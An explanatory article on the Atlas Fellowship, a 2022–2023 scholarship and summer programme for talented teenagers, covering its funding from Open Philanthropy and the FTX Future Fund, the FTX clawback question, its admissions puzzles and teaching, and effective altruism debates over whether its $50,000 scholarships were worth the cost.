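# The Atlas Fellowship: scholarships and summer programmes for talented teenagers, 2022–2023

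## How the programme was founded and funded

The Atlas Fellowship gave talented high school students a scholarship and a free summer programme on reasoning, artificial intelligence and global problems. It ran in 2022 and 2023, mostly in Berkeley, California. Jonas Vollmer, Ashley Lin and Sydney Von Arx started it in spring 2022 with backing from the grantmakers Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) and the FTX Future Fund. The Future Fund's money came from the crypto exchange FTX, which went bankrupt in November 2022. Atlas announced its closure a year later.

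The fellowship came out of two overlapping communities, effective altruism (EA) and rationality. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. Some people in it pay for malaria nets, while others work on existential risk (x-risk), the risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, for instance from advanced AI or engineered pandemics. The rationality community consists of people, many of them connected with the website LessWrong, who study and practise ways to reason better and correct biases. Vollmer, who posts on the EA Forum as Jonas V, had previously run EA Funds, which makes grants from pooled donations, and the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group. The three founders announced the fellowship on LessWrong.

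The Atlas summer programme closely resembled SPARC in the United States and ESPR in Europe, two older, free camps that teach reasoning and mathematics to gifted teenagers, but its large scholarship was new. When the Atlas Fellowship (2022) opened applications on 3 April 2022, it offered $50,000 and an all-expenses-paid summer programme to about 100 students from across the world.

The founders justified spending that much on people so young by writing that many of the world's problems are "bottlenecked on talent". They argued that much of that talent is in high school, where students put their effort into rowing to get into Harvard or into some other laborious proof of academic ability. With money, good company and some courage, these students might start on work that matters now instead of years later.

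The premise about talent suited the funding available at the time. In its launch announcement that February, the FTX Future Fund planned to give away at least $100 million within the year and thought it could in principle spend up to $1 billion. It was especially keen on projects that could grow to absorb tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year. A donor with that much to spend runs short of people to fund before it runs short of money. The claim about college admissions is weaker. A scholarship can pay for university but can't secure a place, so a student who receives $50,000 still has the same reason to take up rowing to improve an application. Atlas seems to have accepted this in practice, since it offered fellows help with applying to top American and British universities, according to the version of its website that carried Atlas Fellowship's *November 2023 Update* (2023).

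### The grants

Open Philanthropy made three grants to Atlas and the Future Fund announced one.

| Grantmaker | Date | Amount | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, through the Centre for Effective Altruism | March 2022 | $5.0 million | Summer programme and scholarships |
| FTX Future Fund | By June 2022 | $5.0 million | Scholarships and summer programme |
| Open Philanthropy | December 2022 | $1.8 million | General support |
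| Open Philanthropy | April 2023 | $2.0 million | General support |
| **Total announced** | | **$13.8 million** | |

The first grant went through the Centre for Effective Altruism, an organisation that supports the EA movement, probably because Atlas itself only came into being that year. (It later prompted a question about a conflict of interest.)

The total is the sum of announced grants, and a charity may receive or spend a different amount. A grantmaker may pay in instalments, pay through an intermediary that covers some of the costs itself, or never pay, as happened to many FTX grantees. A charity may also spend the money years later. According to a copy of its tax return on Siviq, a site that republishes charities' filings, Atlas still owed $1.64 million in grants at the end of 2024, apparently for scholarships that fellows had not yet drawn.

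The Future Fund's $5 million grant to Atlas was large for the fund, but not its largest. By June 2022 the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million (FTX Future Fund, 2022). Its own staff chose Atlas, while other grants came through an open call for applications or from outsiders who were given budgets to make grants on the fund's behalf. The staff had expected that the best of their own picks would mostly find money elsewhere anyway, and experience had not changed their minds. That seems a fair guess for Atlas, since Open Philanthropy already supported it.

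The fund also paid for other work with young people. It gave $300,000 to Ray Amjad for an organisation to identify top young students around the world, and $1 million to Non-trivial Pursuits, which helps students plan careers around pressing problems. It gave up to $490,000 to a nine-week course in machine learning and AI safety for as many as 100 students, or about $4,900 each if every place was filled. The Atlas grant works out to $50,000 for each of 100 fellows, the same amount as the scholarship.

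Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures described the aims of their funding differently. On its page for the first grant, Open Philanthropy placed Atlas within its work on growing the community of people who try to reduce global catastrophic risks, which include disasters short of extinction. Good Ventures, the foundation that pays for much of what Open Philanthropy recommends, described the community in its own page for that grant, Good Ventures' *Atlas Fellowship*, as people working to improve the long-run future. For the $1.8 million grant, Open Philanthropy again wrote of global catastrophic risks, while Good Ventures wrote of "growing and empowering the EA community". Open Philanthropy's page for the last grant differs in the same way from Good Ventures' *Atlas Fellowship* (2023).

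Open Philanthropy probably renamed the focus area and revised its own pages, while Good Ventures kept the older wording. The paired texts otherwise match almost word for word, and Open Philanthropy now files all three grants under "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building". Still, the two descriptions imply different standards for success. A fellow who went on to work against malaria would count as a success for a funder that wants a larger EA community, but would barely count for one that wants more people working on global catastrophes.

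The founders described the programme to students more broadly than either grantmaker did. In the launch post they offered to help applicants pursue their own goals, "especially, but not exclusively" goals that would improve the world. On the 2023 website they listed global poverty and the reform of economic institutions alongside existential risk and AI. The launch post named both grantmakers, but a teenager would have had to look up the grant pages to learn that the funders were building a community.

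From the second grant onwards, Open Philanthropy also described Atlas as working on large-scale talent search, which means finding unusually able people early in order to help them. For the December 2022 grant, it called this applied research. Vollmer's forum profile has much the same description. On that view, the first fellows were partly a pilot group, and the funders were paying partly to learn whether such a programme could grow.

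### FTX's collapse and the risk of clawbacks

FTX and more than a hundred related companies filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. The Future Fund's leaders resigned at about the same time. In a statement that Fortune (2022) reported, they questioned the "legitimacy and integrity" of the businesses behind the fund and said they expected the fund would not honour many of its grants.

This usually meant that grantees still waiting for their money would never receive it. The MIT Media Lab (2022) had planned a Future Fellowship with full tuition, a stipend and $25,000 a year for research costs, but by 16 November it had announced that the fellowship would have no support for 2023–24. Grantees with binding agreements could file claims in the bankruptcy, but only as unsecured creditors, with no assurance of being paid.

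Grantees that had already received their money had a different worry, which was that it could be clawed back. In a clawback, a bankrupt company recovers money that it paid out before it failed. This is meant to treat creditors fairly, because if the company paid some people just before it failed, or moved assets out of reach, everyone else it owed gets less. American law allows two main kinds of claim on behalf of the bankruptcy estate (the pool of assets that goes to creditors under the court's supervision). A preference claim covers payments from the 90 days before the filing, which for FTX means from about mid-August 2022. A fraudulent transfer claim can cover the previous two years, and typically alleges that the company moved assets to frustrate its creditors. That is harder to prove, but it doesn't require the recipient to have done anything wrong or known of any wrongdoing.

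Some Future Fund grants came from the FTX Foundation, a non-profit that was not among the companies that filed for bankruptcy. Its grantees could still face claims, because the estate can in some cases pursue later recipients of the same money. A later recipient has a defence if it gave value in exchange, in good faith and without knowing of a problem with the transfer. This defence suits charities less well than suppliers or employees, because charitable work does not add to the money available to creditors.

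For Atlas, much would have depended on when it was paid. Money that the Future Fund paid in spring 2022 fell outside the 90 days but well within the two years, whereas an instalment paid in September would have been open to the easier claim.

FTX's lawyers tried to recover donations from charities. According to a court-appointed examiner's 2024 report, they worked through a list of more than 1,200 donations, starting with the largest, and judged that the smallest would cost more to recover than they would bring in. By then they had collected about $70 million from over 50 non-profits without going to court, an average of less than $1.4 million each. A $5 million grant, if FTX had paid it, would therefore have been high on the list.

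The deadline for new clawback suits passed in November 2024. Other litigation over FTX continued. In May 2026, a law firm, an auditor and an alleged promoter agreed to pay people who had lost money on the exchange, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fenwick & West to Pay $54 Million in FTX Collapse Settlement* (2026). It is unclear whether any older claim against a charity was still pending in 2026.

### Whether Atlas received the FTX money

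In the EA Forum wiki entry *Atlas Fellowship*, Pablo wrote that the fellowship "has received" the $5 million as of July 2022. This is the most direct statement that Atlas got the money, but it is weak evidence because its footnote cites only the Future Fund's own list of grants.

The Future Fund's grant to Atlas may have been repaid as part of a settlement by Effective Ventures, the legal home of the Centre for Effective Altruism. Open Philanthropy's first grant to Atlas had passed through the Centre. In December 2023 Effective Ventures announced that its British and American charities had together paid the FTX estate $26,786,503, equal to everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. If the Future Fund sent its Atlas grant by the same route that year, the settlement covered it, but Effective Ventures gave no breakdown by project and did not mention Atlas.

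American charities report their finances each year on a public tax return, Form 990, and several websites republish the figures for Atlas Fellowship Inc., the fellowship's legal entity. Siviq's copy of the 2024 return lists contributions of $8.43 million for 2022, $4.45 million for 2023 and $0.30 million for 2024. The 2022 figure was revised from $6.59 million, the amount in the original 2022 return as copied in Cause IQ's *Atlas Fellowship*. The difference of $1.84 million is close to the size of Open Philanthropy's December 2022 grant, which Atlas may at first have left out.

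On either figure, Atlas Fellowship Inc. took in less during 2022 than the $11.8 million that its two funders announced that year. If it received both of Open Philanthropy's 2022 grants in full that year, only about $1.6 million of the total could have come from the Future Fund. But part of the first grant may have stayed with the Centre for Effective Altruism to cover costs there, or arrived later, in which case the Future Fund could have contributed more.

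Donors' tax returns don't settle whether FTX money reached the fellowship either. Grantable's *Atlas Fellowship Inc*, a profile compiled from those returns, lists $11.3 million from four organisations, including $3 million from Effective Ventures' American charity. None of the four is an FTX company, but FTX money could still have come through two of them, National Philanthropic Trust and Vanguard Charitable. Both manage donor-advised funds, accounts from which a donor gives under the manager's name, and the Future Fund had said that it sometimes paid grants from such accounts.

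A repayment is just as hard to find. Atlas's 2023 expenses were $4.46 million, and in Intellispect's copy of its 2023 tax return, all but about $0.87 million of this has a label such as wages, premises or scholarships. Nothing in the 2024 expenses looks like a repayment. So Atlas can't have booked a repayment of the full $5 million as an expense in either year. It could still have repaid a smaller sum in 2023, subtracted a repayment from its contributions, or never held the money.

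By November 2023 the fellowship's website listed Open Philanthropy as its only funder. Atlas may never have received the FTX grant, may have returned it, or may no longer have wanted to advertise the connection. It is unclear whether Atlas received the money and, if so, whether it kept or returned it. The records of the FTX bankruptcy court are the most likely place to find out.

According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, after FTX collapsed Open Philanthropy invited emergency applications from grantees that had lost FTX support and from organisations that wanted to return FTX money to creditors. Within weeks, it granted Atlas $1.8 million. Open Philanthropy described the grant as general support and did not connect it with FTX, so the timing suggests a link but does not establish one. By the time the Atlas Fellowship invited applications for its second year, it had cut the scholarship to $10,000.

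## How students were chosen, paid and taught

In 2022, anyone in the world who was in high school or aged 14 to 19 could apply to the Atlas Fellowship. The fellowship lowered the minimum age to 13 for the second year. Students on a gap year before college could apply in both years.

Atlas looked for intellectual ability, agency, curiosity and what it called an affinity for truth, and expected a promising applicant to have at least three of the four. Agency meant taking on ambitious projects and finding one's own solutions without being told to. An affinity for truth meant seeking out ideas that challenge one's opinions and changing one's mind when the evidence contradicts them. Curiosity could be about almost anything, from statistical mechanics to why plants are green. Atlas gave numbers only for ability, such as 1500 out of 1600 on the SAT or 34 out of 36 on the ACT, the two main American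 admissions tests. Olympiad medals, original research or a demanding personal project also counted. Atlas told students with no such record to try the application problems anyway, because anyone who could solve them would do well.

Atlas had a second list for people who wanted to nominate a student. One sign of ability on it was a rank in the top 1,000 of India's engineering entrance exam, so Atlas probably wrote the list for Indian applicants. It also included an interest in rationality and a habit of taking ideas seriously, which in the rationality community means acting on one's conclusions. The website still had placeholder text under that last item, and it is unclear whether Atlas ever used the list.

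In 2022 the person who nominated a successful applicant received $500 if the student had not already applied. One LessWrong reader worried that this would encourage glowing references for mediocre students. Von Arx replied that nominations were only a way to spread the word and played no part in admissions.

### The application

The application procedure hardly changed between the two years. In an outreach guide from spring 2022, the Atlas Fellowship (2022) described a first form that took less than an hour, a second that took three to five hours, and an interview for invited applicants. It promised no essays. Applications for the first round were open for two weeks, including an extension, and closed on 17 April.

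In 2023 the first form took 30 to 60 minutes and was due by 30 April, or by 14 May for late applicants. The written answers took another two to five hours and were due on 16 May, two days after the late deadline. Applicants who reached the interview stage in late May had a 30-minute video call and sometimes further individual or group interviews, up to 90 minutes in all. Atlas planned to announce its decisions on 10 June, five weeks before the first session in California, which left little time for students who needed to get an American visa.

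Atlas wanted "fresh and weird arguments" and analytical thinking rather than polished prose. One second-stage question was whether aliens would be more likely to enjoy human food or human music. Nobody knows the answer, so applicants had to find something to reason from. They could argue for music because taste depends on a body's chemistry, while rhythm and simple frequency ratios are the same everywhere, or for food because aliens may have no hearing but must take in energy somehow.

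Questions like this are hard to cram for, but they may still favour some backgrounds. One finalist (an applicant who received a smaller award instead of a fellowship) thought that answers needed a certain style to get any attention from the staff, as in applications to American colleges, and that students at elite schools learn this style more easily. This is one person's impression, but the finalist had done well in the process and wanted Atlas to continue.

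In 2022, 111 fellows from 18 countries took part in the summer programme. The number of applicants is unclear, so any acceptance rate would be unreliable.

### The first question

Atlas put the first question of its application on its home page:

- Aisha is analysing Brett's genes, Brett is analysing Carmen's, and Carmen is analysing Darius's.
- Brett has gene A. Aisha and Darius don't. Nobody has told us about Carmen.
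- Is anyone who has gene A analysing the genes of anyone who doesn't?

The answer is yes, whether or not Carmen has the gene. If Carmen has it, then Carmen is a carrier analysing Darius, who is not. If Carmen lacks it, then Brett is a carrier analysing Carmen, who is not. Aisha doesn't affect the answer, because someone without the gene can't be the carrier in the question.

The puzzle is almost certainly adapted from one by Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto. In Levesque's version, Jack, who is married, is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George, who is unmarried. The question is whether a married person is looking at an unmarried one. Brett, Carmen and Darius correspond to Jack, Anne and George, and Atlas added Aisha as a distraction.

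In Scientific American's *Rational and Irrational Thought*, the psychologist Keith Stanovich used Levesque's puzzle to show that intelligence and rationality are different. More than 80 percent of people wrongly answer "cannot be determined". Solving the puzzle requires going through every possibility, which Stanovich called fully disjunctive reasoning. Most people can do this when told to, but few do it unprompted, and people with high IQs are only slightly more likely to. The tendency to avoid this kind of mental shortcut correlates with IQ at only about 0.2 to 0.3. The puzzle was therefore a sensible choice for a programme that wanted to select for rationality as well as intelligence.

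Levesque's puzzle seems to favour people with a lot of mathematics. Cresswell and Speelman (2020), in *Does mathematics training lead to better logical thinking and reasoning?*, gave it to 197 students and academics at an Australian university. Of the students with the weakest mathematical background, 19 percent got it right, compared with 48 percent of second-year mathematics students. Even among research mathematicians, only 53 percent did. The study could not establish whether mathematics teaches people to reason this way or attracts those who already do.

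The published question can't have filtered applicants much, since anyone could look up the original or ask a friend. It also offered only yes and no as answers. Stanovich noted that most people manage the reasoning when "cannot be determined" is not among the choices, and half of those who guess between two answers will be right. The question probably worked better as an advertisement to teenagers who enjoy such puzzles.

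### The scholarship and other awards

Atlas's FAQ described the $50,000 scholarship of 2022 as funding for professional development, such as travel, textbooks, technology, college fees and living costs during an unpaid internship. One of the founders later wrote that the money was for "educational purposes only", which sounds narrower. Readers of the FAQ disagreed about how much freedom fellows had in spending it.

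The payout worked as follows. Atlas put the scholarship, after tax, into a trust fund that its own staff managed. At 18 the fellow could choose between two arrangements:

- **Yearly requests.** The fellow asked each year for a certain amount for certain purposes, and received whatever was left after finishing an undergraduate degree.
- **A lump sum.** Atlas sent the whole amount directly to the fellow.

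The yearly requests were meant to limit scholarship displacement, in which a college reduces a student's financial aid because the student has won money elsewhere. A student who took $50,000 at once might lose much of it this way. The lump sum avoided the paperwork, but Atlas would have had little say over how the fellow then spent it.

About half a year after the first summer, one fellow wrote that most of the fellows they had talked to had spent almost none of their scholarship money, though some had spent a few thousand dollars and others had paid for a first semester of college. This is consistent with Atlas apparently still owing scholarship money at the end of 2024.

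Besides the main scholarship, the fellowship gave smaller awards. A rejected applicant who added up the prizes for 2022 counted 500 finalists at $1,000 each, who also received five books, and 20 awards of $12,000. The $12,000 awards were probably for Atlas India, a separate branch of the fellowship. The applicant also included $1 million for the Atlas Fund, which made quick grants to fellows for experiments, projects and start-ups. By 2023 the fund also offered investments through a partnership with the venture capital firm Metaplanet.

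The two years compare as follows.

| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scholarship | $50,000 | $10,000 |
| Fellows | About 100 planned, 111 took part | Up to 100 planned |
| Finalists | 500 planned, with $1,000 and five books each | Up to 100 planned, with $1,000 and one book each |
| Summer programme | Five sessions, in Berkeley and near Oxford | Two sessions planned in the San Francisco Bay Area, two more possible |
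| Cost of attending | None | None |
| Atlas Fund | $1 million | Offered, amount not stated |

If Atlas had filled every place, its awards, excluding the Atlas Fund, would have totalled $5.74 million in 2022 (including the 20 smaller scholarships) and $1.1 million in 2023, a fall of about 80 percent. The number of full fellowships on offer stayed nearly the same.

Atlas does not seem to have explained the cut publicly. A shortage of money is the obvious possible explanation. Open Philanthropy's grants of December 2022 and April 2023 total $3.8 million, while 100 scholarships of $50,000 would have cost $5 million before any teaching costs. The organisers may also have concluded that a smaller prize would attract much the same students, as some critics were arguing by then.

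The 2023 money had similar uses: tuition, tutoring, project equipment and travel to conferences. Atlas also offered career mentoring and a chat server for fellows from both years. During the year fellows could set up eight-week projects with staff support. In one they modelled infectious diseases with a professor as mentor, and in another they read essays about meaning and belonging.

### The summer programme

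Each session lasted 11 days and had 20 to 30 fellows. The 2022 Berkeley sessions took place in a student residence next to the university campus. Atlas paid for travel, visas, food and housing. According to Grantable's listing, *Atlas Fellowship Program*, there were four to seven hours of workshops and activities a day, all optional. The listing gives the dates of the 2023 sessions under the wrong year but otherwise seems to follow Atlas's own description. Fellows could in principle accept the scholarship without coming to California.

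In 2023 the core subjects were epistemic rationality (forming accurate beliefs), markets, agency, mathematical modelling and integrity. The electives included machine learning, game theory, climate change, ending poverty, mathematical puzzles and the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. According to Grantable, a day might begin with a "morning rant" on paradoxes in thermodynamics, continue with a foam sword fight or a challenge such as building a working food delivery start-up, and end with juggling or trading.

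One of the basic exercises was the Fermi estimate, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi. A Fermi estimate splits an unknown quantity into parts that are easier to guess. In an invented example, a food delivery start-up wants to know how many couriers a city of 120,000 people needs. If one person in 20 orders a meal on a given evening, that makes 6,000 meals. A courier who delivers three meals an hour for five hours delivers 15, so the city needs about 400 couriers.

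This calculation uses three guesses: the share of people who order, the meals per hour and the length of the shift. If each is wrong by a factor of two and all the errors push the result the same way, the result is wrong by a factor of eight. Usually some errors raise the result and others lower it, so they partly cancel, and the typical error is closer to a factor of three. The team would still know that it needs hundreds of couriers and not tens of thousands. It could also see which guess to check first. A day spent counting deliveries would settle the meals per hour, while the share of people who order is harder to observe and could easily be wrong by much more than a factor of two.

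Another exercise was betting on beliefs. Manifold, a company that runs prediction markets, planned it with Atlas for the 2022 sessions. According to Manifold's planning notes, each group of fellows would have its own private market. Real money was forbidden, so fellows would use an internal currency called "clips", which they would earn partly by solving puzzles but mainly by turning up to daily challenges and solving real problems. Clips would exist both as beads in drawstring bags and as a balance on the chat server. Fellows could swap one form for the other and spend them on prizes such as a tungsten cube. The model was the culture of Jane Street, a trading firm where people habitually bet on their opinions. Manifold was to receive $15,000 under a handshake agreement.

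A session on the third day would introduce prediction markets and explain why they might be a good way to combine what different people know. Fellows would then trade on questions that would resolve within the hour, and on others that ran throughout the camp, such as whether dinner would be served on time.

In such a bet, a share might cost 60 clips and pay 100 if dinner is on time and nothing if it isn't. A fellow who thinks dinner has an 80 percent chance of being on time should buy, because they expect to get 80 clips on average, while someone who puts the chance at 40 percent should sell. As people trade, the price moves towards a kind of joint estimate, and a fellow who keeps losing clips learns that events they call 80 percent likely happen less often than that. Manifold also considered giving everyone a fixed 1,000 units with no way of getting more, which would also have taught fellows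 not to stake everything on one trade even when the odds look good.

These were plans, and the actual sessions may have differed. At least some of the trading took place, because one 2022 fellow recalled finding arbitrages (chances to make a safe profit from inconsistent prices) in prediction markets.

### Teaching reasoning or recruiting for a cause

Atlas told applicants in 2023 that it selected for rationality, intelligence and agency, and not for "value alignment", which in effective altruism means sharing the movement's goals. It also said the programme was meant for intellectual and entrepreneurial development, not to change career plans. Instructors were supposed to help fellows clarify and achieve their own values without trying to change them.

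Open Philanthropy wrote of its $1.8 million grant that Atlas helps students "pursue impactful careers", and counted the grant towards enlarging the community that works on global catastrophic risks. These descriptions don't strictly contradict each other, because Atlas could help students pursue careers without choosing the careers for them. But the grant would do little to enlarge that community if every fellow kept their earlier plans, so Open Philanthropy must have expected some of them to change their plans.

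The two positions fit together if one assumes that exposure is enough. One 2022 fellow, whom Atlas later hired as a junior counsellor, made the case in those terms. By this fellow's rough guess, about 60 of the first group planned to study computer science, mathematics or something close to it, and there were fewer than 500 people in the world working full-time on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. On those figures, five new researchers from the whole group would have enlarged the field by at least one percent. A funder who believes that the arguments about AI are sound doesn't need to select students who already agree, or put pressure on those who come. It can pay for able students to hear the arguments and expect that a few will act on them. (The fellow added that producing AI researchers was not all that Atlas was for.)

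According to the same fellow, students read about AI risk before the summer, because the application included an essay on it. Applicants had to analyse the essay and write a counterargument, and the $50,000 gave them a strong reason to read it closely. I would not call this a test of loyalty, since they had to argue against the essay.

An essay on almost any other subject would have tested reasoning as well as one on AI risk, just as the questions about genes and aliens did. By choosing AI risk, Atlas made sure that everyone who reached that part of the application spent some time on the subject, including the many who never became fellows.

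The evidence from the teaching is also mixed. Fermi estimates and betting are useful to a doctor or a shopkeeper, and AGI risk was one of several electives, along with climate change and poverty. But Atlas also gave the 2023 programme a special focus on AI. It said in its FAQ that it drew on rationality and effective altruism, that its staff cared about advanced AI, future pandemics and geopolitical instability, and that it wanted to "transmit a culture". A careful applicant could therefore have known what to expect, although this answer was second from the bottom of the page.

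Whether Atlas was teaching reasoning or seeking converts depends largely on how instructors treated fellows who found the case for AI risk unconvincing, and there is little evidence about that. Vollmer did write in a forum discussion that the staff had been talking about how to make disagreeable people feel welcome at Atlas, which one would not expect of organisers who wanted converts. Most plausibly, Atlas did teach reasoning, and took many of its examples from the problems it hoped some fellows would work on. At least one 2022 fellow did so, and credited the sessions on AGI with inspiring work on a proposal for an international agency to verify AI systems. The proposal was part of a report for the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, and Atlas quoted the fellow's comment on its home page for the next year's applicants.

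## Was the money well spent? The objections and the replies

People in effective altruism began arguing about the scholarships within weeks of Atlas's first call for applications. They argued mostly on the EA Forum, where readers habitually compare a project's cost with what the same money could do elsewhere.

### Whether large grants attract the wrong people

In April 2022 a forum user warned that EA money had become so plentiful, especially for the young, that it would attract people who only pretended to care about the movement's causes. The author knew of 16-year-olds who had received more than the median American salary, and had heard of chat servers where people discussed how to game grant applications. The main example was Atlas, whose $50,000 scholarship with "no strings attached" seemed to the author large enough to overcome most people's reluctance to cheat.

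The worry is as much statistical as moral, because a bigger prize can raise the share of pretenders admitted even if the interviewers are as good as before. In an invented example, a programme accepts 10 percent of its sincere applicants and 5 percent of its pretenders. With 1,000 sincere applicants and 100 pretenders, it admits 100 sincere applicants and 5 pretenders. If a bigger prize raises the number of pretenders to 1,000, it admits 50 of them, a third of the intake.

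The author had little evidence and conceded in the comments that it was hearsay and anecdote. The author also opposed the obvious remedies: stricter funding rules, tests of loyalty to EA and fewer grants to young people.

One of the Atlas founders replied that the money was for educational purposes only. Other readers pointed out that a fellow could take the whole sum at 18, and that someone willing to fake an application would probably not follow a rule about spending. The rule also does not deter many people from faking an application, since most able teenagers expect to pay for college anyway.

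The admissions process gave Atlas a better defence. Applicants had to reason about odd problems, and in 2023 Atlas said it did not select for agreement with EA, so pretending to be altruistic should have helped them little. They could still have cheated on the problems. Non-Trivial, the careers organisation that the Future Fund also supported, gives teenagers much smaller awards and still had to exclude some applicants for dishonesty in 2026. But nobody in the 2022 discussion identified a student who had got into Atlas by pretending.

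### The cost per fellow

On 24 February 2023 a rejected applicant posted a long list of questions for Atlas and Open Philanthropy. The author had attended SPARC, had friends among the fellows, and had just learned of Open Philanthropy's grant of $1.8 million. The post added up the prizes for 2022:

$50,000 × 100 + $12,000 × 20 + $1,000 × 500 + $1,000,000 = $6,740,000

Atlas spent money on the full scholarships, the smaller awards for Atlas India, the finalists' awards and the Atlas Fund. It also paid for instructors, travel and the venue. The author put the full cost at $80,000 to $90,000 per fellow.

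The post doesn't show how the figure was calculated, but it is plausible. The two founding grants totalled $10 million, or about $90,000 for each of the 111 fellows, though some of the money went to other people. The prizes alone come to $67,400 per fellow, including more than $17,000 for finalists' awards, Atlas India and the Atlas Fund. The scholarship and summer programme by themselves probably cost between $60,000 and $75,000 per fellow.

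The post then claimed that $80,000 to $90,000 would save over 20 lives through the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes insecticide-treated nets. Such figures usually come from GiveWell, which estimates how much good charities do per dollar. GiveWell (2021) put the average cost of saving a life with nets at $5,500 for the grants it directed in 2021. A separate GiveWell explainer (2021) gave $4,500 for 2020.

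| Cost per life saved | Lives for $50,000 | Lives for $80,000 | Lives for $90,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4,500 (2020 average) | 11 | 18 | 20 |
| $5,500 (2021 average) | 9 | 15 | 16 |

The claim of "over 20 lives" is therefore true only if saving a life costs less than $4,500 at the top of the author's range, or less than $4,000 at the bottom. Using the more recent figure, the post overstated the number of lives by at least a fifth.

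A net costs only about $5, but saving a life with nets costs thousands of dollars. In GiveWell's example from Guinea, $4,500 delivers about 1,000 nets, of which about 800 are used, protecting about 1,430 people. Around 12 of these people would die in a typical year from any cause. The nets prevent about 0.6 of those deaths a year for roughly two years, saving 1.3 lives in total. GiveWell lowers this to 1.0 because the donation leads other funders to move some of their money away from nets.

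Saving fifteen lives per fellow is still a demanding standard. The 2022 fellow who later worked for Atlas as a junior counsellor accepted the comparison and predicted that the first fellows, including those of Atlas India, would together save more than 2,000 lives. At $5,500 per life, $10 million spent on nets would save about 1,800. Even this optimistic guess puts Atlas only slightly ahead, and the fellow admitted having no hard evidence for it. GiveWell's figures are also uncertain, but they are based on studies of the nets' effects.

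### Whether a smaller scholarship would have been enough

One critic suspected in a post that an unconditional $5,000 would attract just as many good applications, and asked why Atlas had offered $50,000 if $25,000 would bring in 80 to 90 percent of the same people. SPARC and ESPR had by then run for nearly a decade without large scholarships, and their alumni had gone on to universities such as MIT, Stanford and Oxford.

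Non-Trivial has since provided better evidence. It launched an online fellowship for teenagers in December 2022 and received more than 25,000 applications in its first year of running fellowships, according to the EA Forum wiki entry *Non-Trivial*, which Non-Trivial's founder last edited in July 2025. An early job advertisement listed a $500 scholarship, a hundredth of what Atlas had offered. The scholarship later rose to $2,000, and Scholarships360's *Non-Trivial Fellowship*, updated in November 2026, lists awards of $2,000 to $12,000.

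In early 2026 Non-Trivial accepted 532 of 3,823 applicants to an introductory research programme, and their median score on its puzzle test was just below the 99.9th percentile for adults. That programme and the year's fellowship together cost about $300,000, or roughly $550 per completion. Both were online, so they needed no flights or housing.

This makes it hard to believe that Atlas needed $50,000 to find clever teenagers. It is less clear whether it would have found the same ones without that sum. A student with several good offers for the summer might do an online course in the evenings but not give up 11 days for a new organisation with an unfamiliar purpose. Puzzle scores are also weak evidence of agency, which Atlas wanted as well. One defender of Atlas, who would have preferred a scholarship of $10,000 to $30,000, complained that the post had no data on how applicants respond to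 the size of the scholarship, but had none to offer either.

Several replies instead relied on the argument that a few people achieve vastly more than the rest, so a programme should pay almost any price to attract them. One commenter thought that a fellow from the 99th percentile of potential impact could be worth more than ten from the 95th, which would justify an extra $45,000.

Whether the larger scholarship is worth the money depends on which applicants would stay away if it were smaller. Suppose, for illustration, that two in a group of 100 fellows will turn out to be exceptional. Cutting the scholarship from $50,000 to $25,000 saves $2.5 million and, on the post's more optimistic guess, loses 10 percent of the applicants. If exceptional applicants are as likely to stay away as the others, Atlas can expect to lose 0.2 exceptional fellows, so the larger scholarship costs $12.5 million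 for each one it keeps. If the exceptional students are the choosiest and one of the two stays away, the cost is $2.5 million, which a funder might well pay even if it would refuse to pay $12.5 million.

There is some reason to think money matters less to the best students. One critic argued that the large prize might even put off the right people, and called it a filter against commitment. The critic pointed to Charity Entrepreneurship, a programme that had found people to start new charities while offering them little money.

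### The Thiel Fellowship and the freedom to start projects

Defenders of the scholarship often cited the Thiel Fellowship, which the investor Peter Thiel founded in 2011. It paid $100,000 then and now offers $250,000 over two years to young people who skip or leave college to build something new. Arshad (2025) reported for Fortune, in *These Gen Z and millennial founders dropped out of college*, that its former fellows have built companies worth over $100 billion. One commenter thought it at least conceivable that a similar group with less commercial aims would make Atlas's spending worthwhile.

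The record does show how unequal results can be, but it is weak evidence of what the money caused, since some of these founders would surely have started companies anyway. Thiel Fellows also give up college and work on a project for two years, whereas most Atlas fellows went back to school after 11 days. A sceptic doubted that Atlas could attract applicants of the same quality in its first year, without Thiel's publicity. Another reader thought a better counterpart was the Century Fellowship, which Open Philanthropy offers to somewhat older people who are ready to start projects.

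Large awards for teenagers also exist outside EA. The Davidson Institute's *Fellows Scholarship* pays $25,000, $50,000 or $100,000 to gifted students aged 18 or under. They must already have completed a significant piece of work, so the donor knows what it is rewarding, whereas Atlas gave its awards mostly for promise.

Some fellows said that this was the point of the scholarship, because it left room for their own projects, while ordinary scholarships pay for tuition. One fellow could afford college without help but wanted to take a year off to work abroad for a company that might not pay. Atlas's money made this possible, as the fellow's parents would probably not have funded it. A researcher with no connection to Atlas remembered writing corporate software and teaching maths classes to pay for early research, and thought $50,000 would have freed up much of that time.

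A sceptic replied that a young person with a promising idea could apply for a grant to carry it out. The Long-Term Future Fund, for instance, pays living expenses during early research. Other readers answered that its grants take a long time to arrive, and that a teenager who is still exploring has no specific project to describe. This seems the best argument for giving young people money in advance, but it doesn't require giving them $50,000 each. Atlas could have given everyone a few thousand dollars and kept the rest for fellows who came back with a plan, much as it did on a smaller scale with the Atlas Fund. Most fellows had spent little of their scholarships by early 2023, so few would have noticed the difference at first.

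### Who needed the money

The author of the February 2023 post had heard from friends that many fellows' parents could already pay for college. In reply, a fellow published the results of a poll that Vollmer had taken among the fellows, with 50 to 60 responses:

| Answer | Fellows |
|---|---|
| Parents already pay for everything | 7 |
| Already have a full scholarship | 9 |
| A full scholarship would help with a career or reduce loans | 36 |
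| Could attend a better college if money were no concern | 23 |

The last answer overlaps with the others. The fellow who published the poll expected to receive no money from home after moving out, and to take on about $150,000 of debt at a leading American or British university even with the scholarship.

The post's author objected that the poll's wording gave fellows a reason to say they would benefit from a full scholarship if they saw even a one percent chance that the poll would lead to one. The fellow doubted that this was enough to make people lie, and counted 12 acquaintances who could not easily afford college and 5 who could.

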